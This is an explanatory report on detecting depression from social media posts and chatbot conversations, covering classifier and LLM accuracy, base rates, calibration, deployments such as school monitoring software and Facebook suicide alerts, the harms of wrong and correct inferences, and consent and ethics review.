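Posts predicted much less in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 1,006 Twitter users who completed nine questionnaires, one on depression and eight on other aspects of mental health, and shared a year of Twitter activity. They trained a linear model on 70% of the sample to predict depression scores from LIWC word categories, and tested it on the rest.

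The correlation between the scores predicted from tweets and the actual scores was 0.16, so the predictions explained 2.5% of the variation in depression. Age and gender alone explained 3.9%, and adding the tweets raised this only to 4.5%.

The signal was not specific to depression. Without retraining, the model also explained 4.1% of the variation in generalised anxiety and 3.5% in schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia. It predicted social anxiety as well as it predicted depression. A high score from such a model might indicate distress, but not which kind.

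Kelley and colleagues then compared two kinds of label on the same people. A classifier trained to separate users above and below a questionnaire cut-off had an AUC of 0.56. When they instead labelled people as depressed for using depression-related keywords in their tweets, the AUC was 0.83. Only half of the people who used those keywords met the questionnaire's cut-off. The users and tweets were the same in both tests, so differences in platform or recruitment cannot explain why the classifier was better at finding people who talk about depression than people who have it.

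A better model would probably explain more than 2.5% of the variation. LIWC ignores word order and context, and on average participants had written only about a fifth of the material. The rest included retweets and posts they had liked. Each questionnaire covered recent symptoms, while the tweets went back a year. More text helped somewhat, but even a model built on the quarter of users with the most tweets explained only about 4%.

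Facebook results are generally better. In *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression, BERT embeddings of Facebook posts predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.31. Age and gender alone reached 0.25, so in this study too, much of the predictive power was available without reading the posts. Combining age and gender with the embeddings gave 0.32.

### Language models against questionnaires

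The largest recent validation of a language model used conversations rather than social media posts. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) comes from Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available LLM, to read a user's first week of conversations and estimate the PHQ-9 score the user had entered before starting. They trained it on 3,111 users who had entered scores, plus more users whose scores other models had estimated.

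On 422 users kept out of training, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.67, and the AUC for detecting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more was 0.88. Tieleman and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on everyday text. Liu and colleagues had obtained correlations of 0.36 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages from 120 people, and Ricard and colleagues had an AUC of 0.63 for Instagram posts. The gap probably has more to do with the text than with the model, since people who open a mental health chatbot tend to describe their mood and sleep at length, which few people do on a public profile.

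Some of the other figures are inflated because 80% of the test users scored 10 or more. The model's positive predictive value was 0.91 and its F1 was 0.92, but flagging everyone would have given 0.80 and 0.89. The model flagged 92% of the people who scored 10 or more and cleared only 64% of those who scored lower. Its estimates were also too close to the average, and it put one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right severity band.

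On a scale of 0 to 27, its estimates missed the actual score by 4.0 points on average. The scores of all the users had a standard deviation of 6.4, so if they followed a bell curve, giving everybody the average score would miss by about 5 points.

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current LLMs on about 2.4 million private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The LLMs had to predict the adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires on subjects such as social support, online discrimination and sleep, but not depression. Predicted scores could be close to the reported ones on average without showing which adolescents were doing better or worse than others.

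The LLMs did better on experiences that leave visible traces, such as hostile messages, than on those that depend on how a person feels about them. They often took friendly messages as evidence that an adolescent felt supported when the adolescent had reported otherwise. Several symptoms of depression, including loss of pleasure and feelings of worthlessness, are also private, so a longer message history may not be enough to detect them.

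### What a flag means in the general population

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when few of the people it examines are depressed. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* conservatively estimates that 8.1% of American adults have depression at any one time. Among 10,000 adults, that is 810 people with depression and 9,190 without it. A classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% would correctly flag 648 of the 810 and wrongly flag 1,838 of the 9,190. Only 26% of the 2,486 people flagged would be depressed, compared with 80% on a test set split evenly between people with and without depression.

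The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of people who are depressed, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}.$$

Before classification, the odds that a random adult is depressed are 810 to 9,190, or about 1 to 11. A flag from this classifier multiplies those odds by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, raising them to about 4 to 11. For half of the flagged people to be depressed, the specificity would have to be about 93%.

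Brody and Hughes report that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, between August 2021 and August 2023, up from 8.2% in 2013–2014. Some of the rise could be due to the survey's switch to having participants answer these questions on a computer. If 13.1% of people are depressed, the classifier flags 2,786 of every 10,000, and 1,048 of those flagged (38%) are depressed.

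The rate of depression also depends on how it is defined. Gallup (2026) asked American adults whether they currently had depression or were being treated for it, and 19.1% said yes. At that rate, 49% of flagged people would be depressed. The rate varies with income too. In the survey by Brody and Hughes, 22.1% of people with family incomes below the poverty line had depression, compared with 7.4% of those with at least four times that income. A flag would be right 53% of the time in the poorer group and 24% in the richer one, even if the classifier were equally accurate for both.

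Few classifiers for everyday posts have reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity when checked against records or questionnaires. The table applies the accuracy figures above to 10,000 people. The Facebook row uses the approximate values implied by an AUC of 0.69, and the Twitter row uses the figures for the questionnaire-based classifier that Kelley and colleagues trained on their full sample. The last row uses the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity, both 85% at the usual cut-off of 10.

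| Method | Sensitivity, specificity | Flagged at 8.1% | Share of them depressed | Flagged at 13.1% | Share of them depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 80%, 80% | 2,486 | 26% | 2,786 | 38% |
| Facebook posts | 64%, 64% | 3,827 | 14% | 3,967 | 21% |
| Tweets | 33%, 79% | 2,197 | 12% | 2,257 | 19% |
| Chatbot conversations | 92%, 64% | 4,054 | 18% | 4,334 | 28% |
| PHQ-9 | 85%, 85% | 2,067 | 33% | 2,417 | 46% |

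Each study defined depression in its own way, so the rows do not all measure the same thing. They still show how much a test set can inflate a model's results. The chatbot model's positive predictive value falls from 91% among Ash's users to 28% at the national rate.

The PHQ-9 also raises many false alarms, so false alarms alone are no reason to reject a classifier. But a questionnaire is normally a first step. The person answers it knowingly, and a clinician can then talk to them. According to Eichstaedt and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults where accurate diagnosis, treatment and follow-up are available. A classifier could have a similar role, and the researchers suggest using one to decide who should fill in a questionnaire or see a clinician.

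Suppose 8.1% of people are depressed, and everyone flagged by the invented classifier then completes the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 would flag 551 of the 648 depressed people and 276 of the 1,838 others, so two thirds of those still flagged would be depressed. The two steps together would miss 259 of the original 810 depressed people, or nearly a third. It is optimistic to assume, as this calculation does, that the two tests' errors are independent, because an anxious person may both write like a depressed person and score highly on the PHQ-9.

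Comparisons with doctors need the same care. In *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017) reported that their models compared favourably with general practitioners' average success in diagnosing depression. Their sample had 105 people with depression and 99 without, a much higher rate of depression than among general practitioners' patients. They acknowledge that the doctors' figures came from a separate population.

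### Calibration

Many classifiers return a number that looks like a probability. A classifier is calibrated if those numbers match the actual rates, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% are depressed. AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every score would make calibrated probabilities wrong but leave AUC unchanged.

Training on equal numbers of depressed people and controls makes scores too high for general use. If a classifier trained this way, and calibrated on its own data, gives someone 80%, that is odds of 4 to 1, assuming half of all people are depressed. If the true rate is 8.1%, multiplying those odds by 810 / 9,190, the ratio of depressed people to others, gives 0.35 to 1, or 26%. At that rate, only people with an original score above about 92% are more likely than not to be depressed. This correction assumes that depressed people and others write the same way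 in the population as in the training data, which is often untrue when the controls are unusual.

LLMs that score symptoms directly have no training set of this kind, but their scores can still be systematically too high or too low. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested this on transcripts of 189 interviews, not on posts. The study combined 11 LLMs with different prompts and ways of reading and adding up the answers to make 880 "raters". Lin had them all rate the same interviews and compared their ratings with each participant's PHQ-8 score (the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts).

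The typical rater ranked people fairly well, with a median AUC of 0.75. But the share of people flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, while 30% had actually scored 10 or more. Two raters based on different LLMs, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, one would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who scored 10 or more, while the other would flag 80 and miss one. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of the participants.

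Small changes to the prompt could have large effects. Some prompts required a letter from A to D, with A meaning "not at all". Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Users can't see such effects if a developer reports only an AUC.

As a remedy, Lin took 40 people with known PHQ-8 scores and moved each rater's cut-off until it flagged about the right share of them. Accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. However, 75% is only slightly better than the roughly 70% accuracy of flagging nobody. Raters that flagged the same number of people still chose different people, so adjusting the cut-offs could not make them agree completely.

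A calibration may also stop working when the setting changes. Lin measured how much each rater overestimated scores in the first set of interviews, then subtracted that amount from the rater's scores in a second set. The second set had 86 interviews, with an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. The median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had scored 10 or more. Cut-offs chosen to match the share of depressed people transferred better, flagging 37%. Moving from interviews to posts, or from one platform to another, is a bigger change than moving between these two sets of interviews.

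### Estimating rates for whole populations

A public health agency might only need to know how many people are depressed, not which ones. But false alarms and missed cases rarely cancel out, so mistakes about individuals usually distort the count too. In the example with 8.1% prevalence, the classifier flags 24.9% of people, about three times the true rate.

If the agency knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the figure. The flagged rate is the sum of the depressed people whom the classifier finds and the others whom it wrongly flags:

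$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi).$$

Solving for the true rate $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.2486 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.081, the correct answer.

The formula is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the classifier has a specificity of 80% among its test users but 75% in the population, it flags 29.5% of people and the corrected rate is 15.8%, almost double the true rate. The resulting errors are larger for weak classifiers because the formula divides by a smaller number. For the Twitter classifier in the table, that number is 0.33 + 0.79 − 1 = 0.12, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by about eight points.

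This problem occurs in practice with the PHQ-9. With a specificity of 85%, it would flag 15% of people even if nobody were depressed. The national survey flagged only 13.1%, so the formula gives an impossible rate of −2.7%. The questionnaire's specificity must be higher in the general population than in the studies that measured it, probably because those studies included more people with other illnesses or some distress. The accuracy of detecting depression from posts is also likely to differ between studies and the general population.

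Estimates can also be wrong when error rates differ between groups. Suppose two groups each have a true rate of 8.1%, but the specificity is 80% in one and 75% in the other. Using 80% for both gives estimates of 8.1% and 15.8%, so the second group's rate wrongly appears almost twice as high. The agency would have to measure the error rates in each group separately, and measure them again whenever language changes. Average error rates only work if each group makes up the same share of the test sample as it does of the population.

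Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019), in *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, show what can happen without such a correction. They avoided one common source of bias by drawing a random sample of about 48,000 Twitter users in the United States instead of collecting people who mention mental health. They applied a neural classifier trained on the CLPsych data, which has equal numbers of depressed users and controls. It classed 30.2% of the sample as likely to have depression, compared with a National Institutes of Health (NIH) estimate of 6.7%.

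The classifier's errors alone could explain the gap, even if depression were no more common on Twitter than in the US population. If 6.7% of the users were depressed and the classifier found 80% of them, a specificity of 73% would produce a flagged rate of 30.2%. Fewer than one in five of the flagged users would then be depressed. Amir and colleagues point out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the NIH counts major depressive episodes while the classifier may also respond to milder depression, and because they had not adjusted the sample to match the US population.

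The researchers put more weight on differences between groups. Like the NIH, they estimated higher rates of depression among younger people and women. But their classifier found more depression among Black and Hispanic users than among White users, while the NIH reported the highest rate among White people. They suggest that unequal access to care and the stigma of reporting illness may lead official figures to undercount depression among Black and Hispanic people, or that a classifier trained mainly on White users may overestimate depression in posts written in other dialects.

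The second explanation requires only a very small difference in error rates. Suppose the true rates are 8.0% among White users and 6.4% among the others (invented figures, in the ratio that one national survey found), and the sensitivity is 80% in both groups. If the specificity is 75% for White users and 74% for the others, the classifier flags a slightly larger share of the others, which reverses the true order. The agreement on gender is also weak evidence, because women use "I" and "me" more, which could raise their false alarm rate.

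Researchers could track changes over time more safely than absolute levels. If the error rates stay constant, they don't change the direction of a trend, and a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would show a rise of 0.6 points for every point that depression rises. But error rates change when words change meaning, as they did during the pandemic. Gulino and Petrucci used their LLM-based index to follow depression risk in mental health forums on Reddit through 2024 and 2025, and left validation on clinical samples to future work. Without that validation, nobody can tell whether a rise in the index comes from a change in the forums' members or in how the model scores their posts.

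Measuring the error rates requires a sample of people from the population whose condition is known, and researchers with such a sample can estimate the rate of depression directly from it. In Lin's study, adding the LLM's ratings of everyone else to the data from 40 labelled people did not make the estimates more precise. The margins were 25 percentage points wide from end to end with the labelled people alone and 27 with the ratings added.

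## How inferred mental health status has been used, and with what harm

Charities, social networks and schools have acted on guesses about people's mental health since at least 2014, and few have published how often the guesses were right. An inferred mental health status is a conclusion about someone's mental health that another party draws from the person's behaviour, rather than from something the person disclosed for that purpose. Most systems in use look for signs of suicide risk or distress, but Neolth, a wellness app for students, flags signs of depression as well as self-harm. According to its study protocol, *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills*, clinicians review each flag and notify the school if they think someone should step in. Suicide-risk systems are still a fair guide to how a depression classifier would work in practice, because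 they read the same sort of text and someone has to decide how to respond to each flag.

### Alerts to Twitter followers

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in emotional distress, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Samaritans Radar. Anyone who signed up got an email when someone they followed posted a tweet containing certain words or phrases. Responsible Data gives "I hate myself" as an example. The email linked to the tweet, in case they had missed it, and to advice on offering support.

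The charity drew on a 2013 study that linked the rate of at-risk tweets to suicide rates. A link between two rates does not show that any particular tweet comes from someone in danger, and a list of phrases will also match jokes and song lyrics.

Nobody told people that the Samaritans' app was scanning their tweets, or asked for their consent. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, as ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported, but only if they had heard of the app. Many objectors were from the mental health community on Twitter. They expected people to censor their own tweets, which would make Twitter a worse place to find support, and pointed out that bullies could sign up as easily as friends. More than 1,200 people signed a petition against the app, according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears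 it could be used to troll*.

Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It also deleted all the data, which protected the people who had been monitored but means nobody can now find out how many alerts were false or whether any led to help. Samaritans describes misuse by bullies as a possibility, not as something that had happened.

### Facebook's calls to the police

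After several people streamed their suicides live in early 2017, Facebook expanded a system that scores posts and comments for signs of suicidal thoughts. Trained reviewers check high-scoring posts, along with posts that worried users have reported, and can call the local police. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) described the system as probably the world's largest programme of its kind. In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year.

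Facebook would not say how many of these were real emergencies, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). The company told the Times that it did not track what happened after its calls, for privacy reasons. The Times therefore requested police reports and obtained four:

- In Ohio, a woman had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. She told the officer who found her that she had no suicidal thoughts. The officer told her to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation.
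- In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a man was streaming a suicide attempt. Two callers had been unable to tell the police where he was, but Facebook supplied his phone's coordinates, and officers got him to a hospital.
- In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called 53 minutes after the police had first heard of a man streaming his suicide. He was already dead.
- In Macon, Georgia, Facebook called after officers had found a teenager who was streaming an attempt. She survived.

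Three of these people were attempting suicide on video, so the difficulty was reaching them in time. Only the Ohio case depended on interpreting text, and it is hard to say whether the interpretation was wrong. The psychologist Matthew Nock told Scientific American that most people who attempt suicide deny considering it when they talk to mental health professionals, so a denial to a police officer does not prove that the alarm was false. The Times does not say whether software or another user flagged the Ohio woman's post.

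Human readers also misread posts. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes the case of Alicia Raimundo, who posted lyrics by the band Billy Talent that an acquaintance reported as suicidal. Police came to her hotel room in New York, took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours.

### Teenagers' moods and advertising

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document that Facebook had written for an advertiser. The document covered 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work, according to The Conversation's *Protecting young people’s privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties*. In it, Facebook claimed it could tell when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional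 state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. But it admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

The dispute reopened in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company (now called Meta), testified to the US Senate. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), she said that Meta combined posts, deleted posts, photos and private conversations with information from data brokers to identify teenagers in a fragile emotional state, and sold access to them. According to the allegations described in a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to Zuckerberg (Grassley, 2025), if a girl took down a selfie, advertisers would show her ads for weight-loss supplements and beauty products.

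Grassley's office had also obtained internal messages about the 2017 story. Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

The messages undermine Facebook's public denial, but they do not show that an advertiser ever reached a particular teenager this way. Neither the letter nor Wynn-Williams's answers name an advertiser or campaign. Wynn-Williams also cites a patent application for estimating traits such as emotional stability, but companies apply for patents on many things they never build.

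A classifier too inaccurate for clinical use could still be useful to an advertiser, who loses little by showing an ad to someone who isn't depressed. By the earlier estimate for Facebook posts, 21% of the people flagged would be depressed, compared with 13% of everyone.

### Monitoring in schools

American schools buy software that tracks what students write and search for. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Twelve monitor students around the clock, seven offer to monitor social media and ten use AI to flag activity. Only six mention a human team that reviews the flags, and two may have their own staff contact the police.

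Gaggle monitors about six million students in 1,500 districts, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Its software scans school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, and sends a screenshot of each suspect passage to the company's reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they think the passage may be serious, and phone if danger seems imminent. If nobody at the school answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

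Information about false alarms is scarce because the companies don't disclose it, but journalists have obtained some figures from school districts. The table combines figures from Bryan and Lurye's article, Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, and The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. New Franklin uses a product called Bark, and the other districts use Gaggle.

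| District | Period | Alerts | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Staff judged almost two thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 were for suicide |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |
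| New Franklin, Missouri | Since 2022 | Hundreds of thousands | The district has about 400 students |

The districts cannot be counting the same thing. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its figure comes to about one alert a year for every 800 students, while Vancouver's software flagged one student in ten. Polk's number comes from its school safety officers and may include only the cases that reached them. New Franklin's figure works out to 500 or more alerts per student, far too many for anyone to read carefully. Staff there give higher priority to students who set off alerts more often.

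The most informative figure comes from Lawrence, where only about one alert in three was worth passing on, even though Gaggle's reviewers screen flags before they reach a school. The alerts cover violence and nudity as well as mental health, and the schools' own staff decided what counted as a nonissue. Nobody can work out the software's sensitivity from such data, because a district does not learn about students who were in danger and set off no alert.

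Even these figures took effort to get. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a group of current and former Lawrence students is suing the district over the software, and that in summer 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees for violating the state's open records law.

### Harm from wrong inferences

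Most false alarms lead only to an awkward conversation for the student. More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework, and the software flagged one student there for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Neosho, Missouri, an administrator arrived one morning to find 26 alerts about students who were researching suicide for a class.

Other cases did more harm. Police woke a 16-year-old Neosho girl and her family in the middle of the night because of a poem, according to Reason's *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides* (2024). The harshest outcome in Lurye's article followed a supposed threat rather than a sign of illness. A 13-year-old in Tennessee was strip-searched and spent a night in jail after making an offensive joke in a school chat that Gaggle was monitoring. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school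 had not used the product as intended. Schools that use one product to detect both threats and signs of mental illness may treat a distressed student as a suspect.

Polk County's 72 hospitalisations took place under Florida's Baker Act, which lets authorities require an evaluation of people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic. It is unknown how many of the Polk County students were in danger, and any who were not got no benefit from the examination to offset such trauma.

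Cases of depression that a system misses are harder to trace. When a system doesn't flag someone, that can also reassure adults who would otherwise have asked if something was wrong, but the published cases don't show how often this happens.

### Harm from correct inferences

Better accuracy would not prevent the harms in this group, because they happen when the software is right.

The results can leak. When reporters asked Vancouver's school district for records about the Gaggle software, the district mistakenly sent them links to almost 3,500 student documents, with the names left in and no password protection. Students had written about depression, suicide, eating disorders and heartbreak, some of them in role-play with AI chatbots. Gaggle now requires a login to view the screenshots after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that emergency contacts can act quickly at night.

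The documents potentially revealed to school staff that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board about a student whose unsupportive family learned that the student was LGBTQ+ because of a Gaggle alert about self-harm. Another Durham student confided in a teacher in a mental health assignment after the teacher promised confidentiality. The teacher did not know that the district was testing Gaggle, which passed on what the student wrote. The board stopped using the software in 2023. That year, Gaggle announced that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but this does not help a student who mentions both sexuality and self-harm in one document.

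A correct alert can also damage a child's trust in their parents. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors a child's phone. About a quarter said the alert had reduced their child's trust in them. Nearly a third restricted their child's phone use, which a teenager may see as punishment for being unwell and a reason to say less next time.

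Some students change their behaviour because they are watched, whether or not the software flags them. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on a school laptop, including questions about menstruation. A Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they know what gets flagged. The students with the most to hide are probably the quickest to find them, which would make the software worse at detecting those students.

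If Wynn-Williams's account is right, advertising to unhappy teenagers is another harm of this kind, because it works only when the inference is correct. People also fear that an employer might reject an applicant, or an insurer might raise a customer's price, because software has inferred depression from the person's posts. None of the cases above involves either, but such cases could easily stay hidden, since applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

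### Who bears the harm

Groups with higher rates of depression have more to lose from correct inferences. LGBTQ+ students are more likely than others to be depressed or suicidal and to look for support online, so monitoring software is more likely to infer something true and private about them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, surveys students at monitored schools every year, and The Pitch reports some of the 2024 results. Among LGBTQ+ students, 55% said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble over flagged activity, compared with 41% of other students, and 18% said the software had outed them or someone they knew. Including acquaintances inflates these figures, and may widen the gap between the groups if LGBTQ+ students know more LGBTQ+ students.

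Errors also differ by race and gender. Models trained on Facebook posts barely tracked depression among Black users, while language models rated the same sentence as angrier when it was written in African American Vernacular English. Software with both faults could miss a Black student's depression and report the same student as a threat. O'Daffer and colleagues list higher false-positive rates for Black students among the possible effects of school monitoring, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' error rates. Many programs are also more likely to miss distress in men, so a service that uses them to decide whom to offer help would probably reach fewer of the men who need it.

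Income also matters, because a student who has only the school's device cannot keep private searches off the school's system.

### The case for acting on posts

Fewer than half of Americans with depression had received therapy in the past year, according to the 2021–2023 national survey. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents. School counsellors are scarce, and RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) attributes much of the monitoring software's appeal to shortages of money and staff.

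Some people who are monitored want to be noticed. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent near Seattle, described a middle school student, possibly a trafficking victim, who typed messages knowing that a staff member would read them through Gaggle. Enfield saw this as the student's way of asking for help.

There are also convincing accounts of individual rescues. Tracy Clements, then director of counselling in Neosho, doubted that the software would be any use until it reported that a student had searched for the lethal dose of a medicine. Unable to reach the parents, Clements drove to the house and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Researchers at RAND, a research institute, heard similar accounts when they interviewed school staff and health workers, according to K-12 Dive, including cases that the schools' other programmes would not have caught. These accounts show that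 the software sometimes finds someone in danger, but not how often it does so or how many people it harms for each one it helps.

In Burke and colleagues' survey, 32% of the parents first learned of their child's risk from the alert, and 72% said that it had brought them closer. These results seem encouraging, but the researchers deliberately left out parents whom the alert did not worry, so the survey provides no evidence about false alarms. They also asked only parents, who may be wrong about how their children reacted to the alert. About two thirds of the children were already in treatment.

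Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon in 2020, and the company credits the software with reducing that number to zero over the next four years. If the old rate had continued, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a district is most likely to try new software after an unusually bad period, when numbers would probably have fallen anyway. Clements had also set up a community task force and gives the software only part of the credit.

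*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares changes in youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 between 65 counties that used Beacon continuously and 1,236 that did not. Comparing changes cancels out lasting differences between counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

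There are reasons to doubt that Beacon caused all of this. Counties that tried Beacon and dropped it are not in the group of continuous users, and districts that can keep paying for it may also have more counsellors. A county's suicide rate also includes young people whose schools never used Beacon. If half of a county's young people were monitored, Beacon would have had to prevent 53% of suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4%, which is hard to believe of a program that only sends alerts. The evaluation says that its design limits causal conclusions, but GoGuardian (2025) omits this caution when it claims a "proven track record".

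RAND's 2023 review found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from such programs, and no research showing how they affect youth suicide. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the review, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve prevention where there are too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor.

Owasso's experience supports the same conclusion. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student there, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. That school year, the district received 168 Gaggle alerts for harassment. Adults already had warnings that did not depend on software, and a federal investigation later found that the district had met some families' reports of sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference".

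The response to a flag may therefore matter as much as the flag's accuracy. The US Department of Veterans Affairs scans medical records rather than social media posts, and offers appointments to veterans whom its software rates as high-risk. The Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths among participants than among other veterans. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when software for the school chatbot Alongside detects a possible risk, the bot first asks the student whether it has understood correctly. A student who confirms a severe problem gets a severity questionnaire, a crisis line and help with a safety plan, and the system notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours, since people in danger sometimes deny it.

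## Consent, re-identification and the law on inferred health data

Most people whose posts are run through a depression classifier are never asked whether the result is correct, and few learn that anyone has reached a conclusion about them. The school chatbot Alongside, by contrast, asks students whether it has understood them correctly. Amir and colleagues ran a classifier over a random sample of Twitter users and labelled about 14,500 of them as likely to have depression, though nobody had asked them about their health.

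A record of someone's inferred depression takes little effort to create. Posts are public, so a researcher or company can collect them without asking. They may contain only jokes, complaints about sleep and talk about work, so nobody handles them as medical data. The model creates the sensitive information when it gives the account a depression score. SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health*, a commentary from a British society for technology law, calls this "second-order processing".

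A person can acquire a record of inferred depression status by being picked as a control. For *Then and Now*, a doctoral student read the tweets of people in the CLPsych control group and recorded whether each showed signs of depression. Researchers who use a questionnaire have to ask people first, but only 14 of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed used one.

### Why much of the research skips full ethics review

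In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people including one from outside the institution, must approve federally funded research on human subjects. Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017), in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, explain that the rules cover research in which investigators interact with people or obtain "identifiable private information" about them. A study of existing data can be exempt if the data are public, or if the researchers record them in a way that hides who the subjects are.

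*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* and *Then and Now* both received exemptions under the federal rules at 45 CFR 46.104. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, published in July 2026, also received an exemption. It describes a model that infers signs of a personality disorder from Reddit posts. The model's developers acknowledged that the posters had not explicitly consented and might not expect their words to inform mental health algorithms.

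Researchers disagree about whether the rules on human subjects research apply to social media posts. Benton and colleagues say that collecting posts is human subjects research and that even an exempt study has to apply to the IRB for its exemption. One anonymous reviewer of their paper thought that a study might not qualify for an exemption if it included account names, while another thought that health research on public posts did not involve human subjects. Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018) found in *From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"* that members of British ethics committees also vary widely in their views.

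The current federal definition of a human subject also covers people about whom an investigator "generates" identifiable private information, which could include a depression score. But information is private under the rules if people can reasonably expect that nobody will observe it or make it public, and the rules do not specify how this applies to a conclusion drawn from public posts. Under the same rules, IRBs should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a board can review how a team will store its data but not an insurer's later use of the published method.

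*A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) examined 129 papers published between 2013 and 2022. Only 24% mentioned consent, including those that explained why the researchers had not sought it, and 39% mentioned an ethics board. 8% described a plan to inform the people or communities they had studied, while 96% gave their criteria for including people, which other researchers need to repeat the experiment. The review counted only what papers mentioned, so some teams may have done more than they reported.

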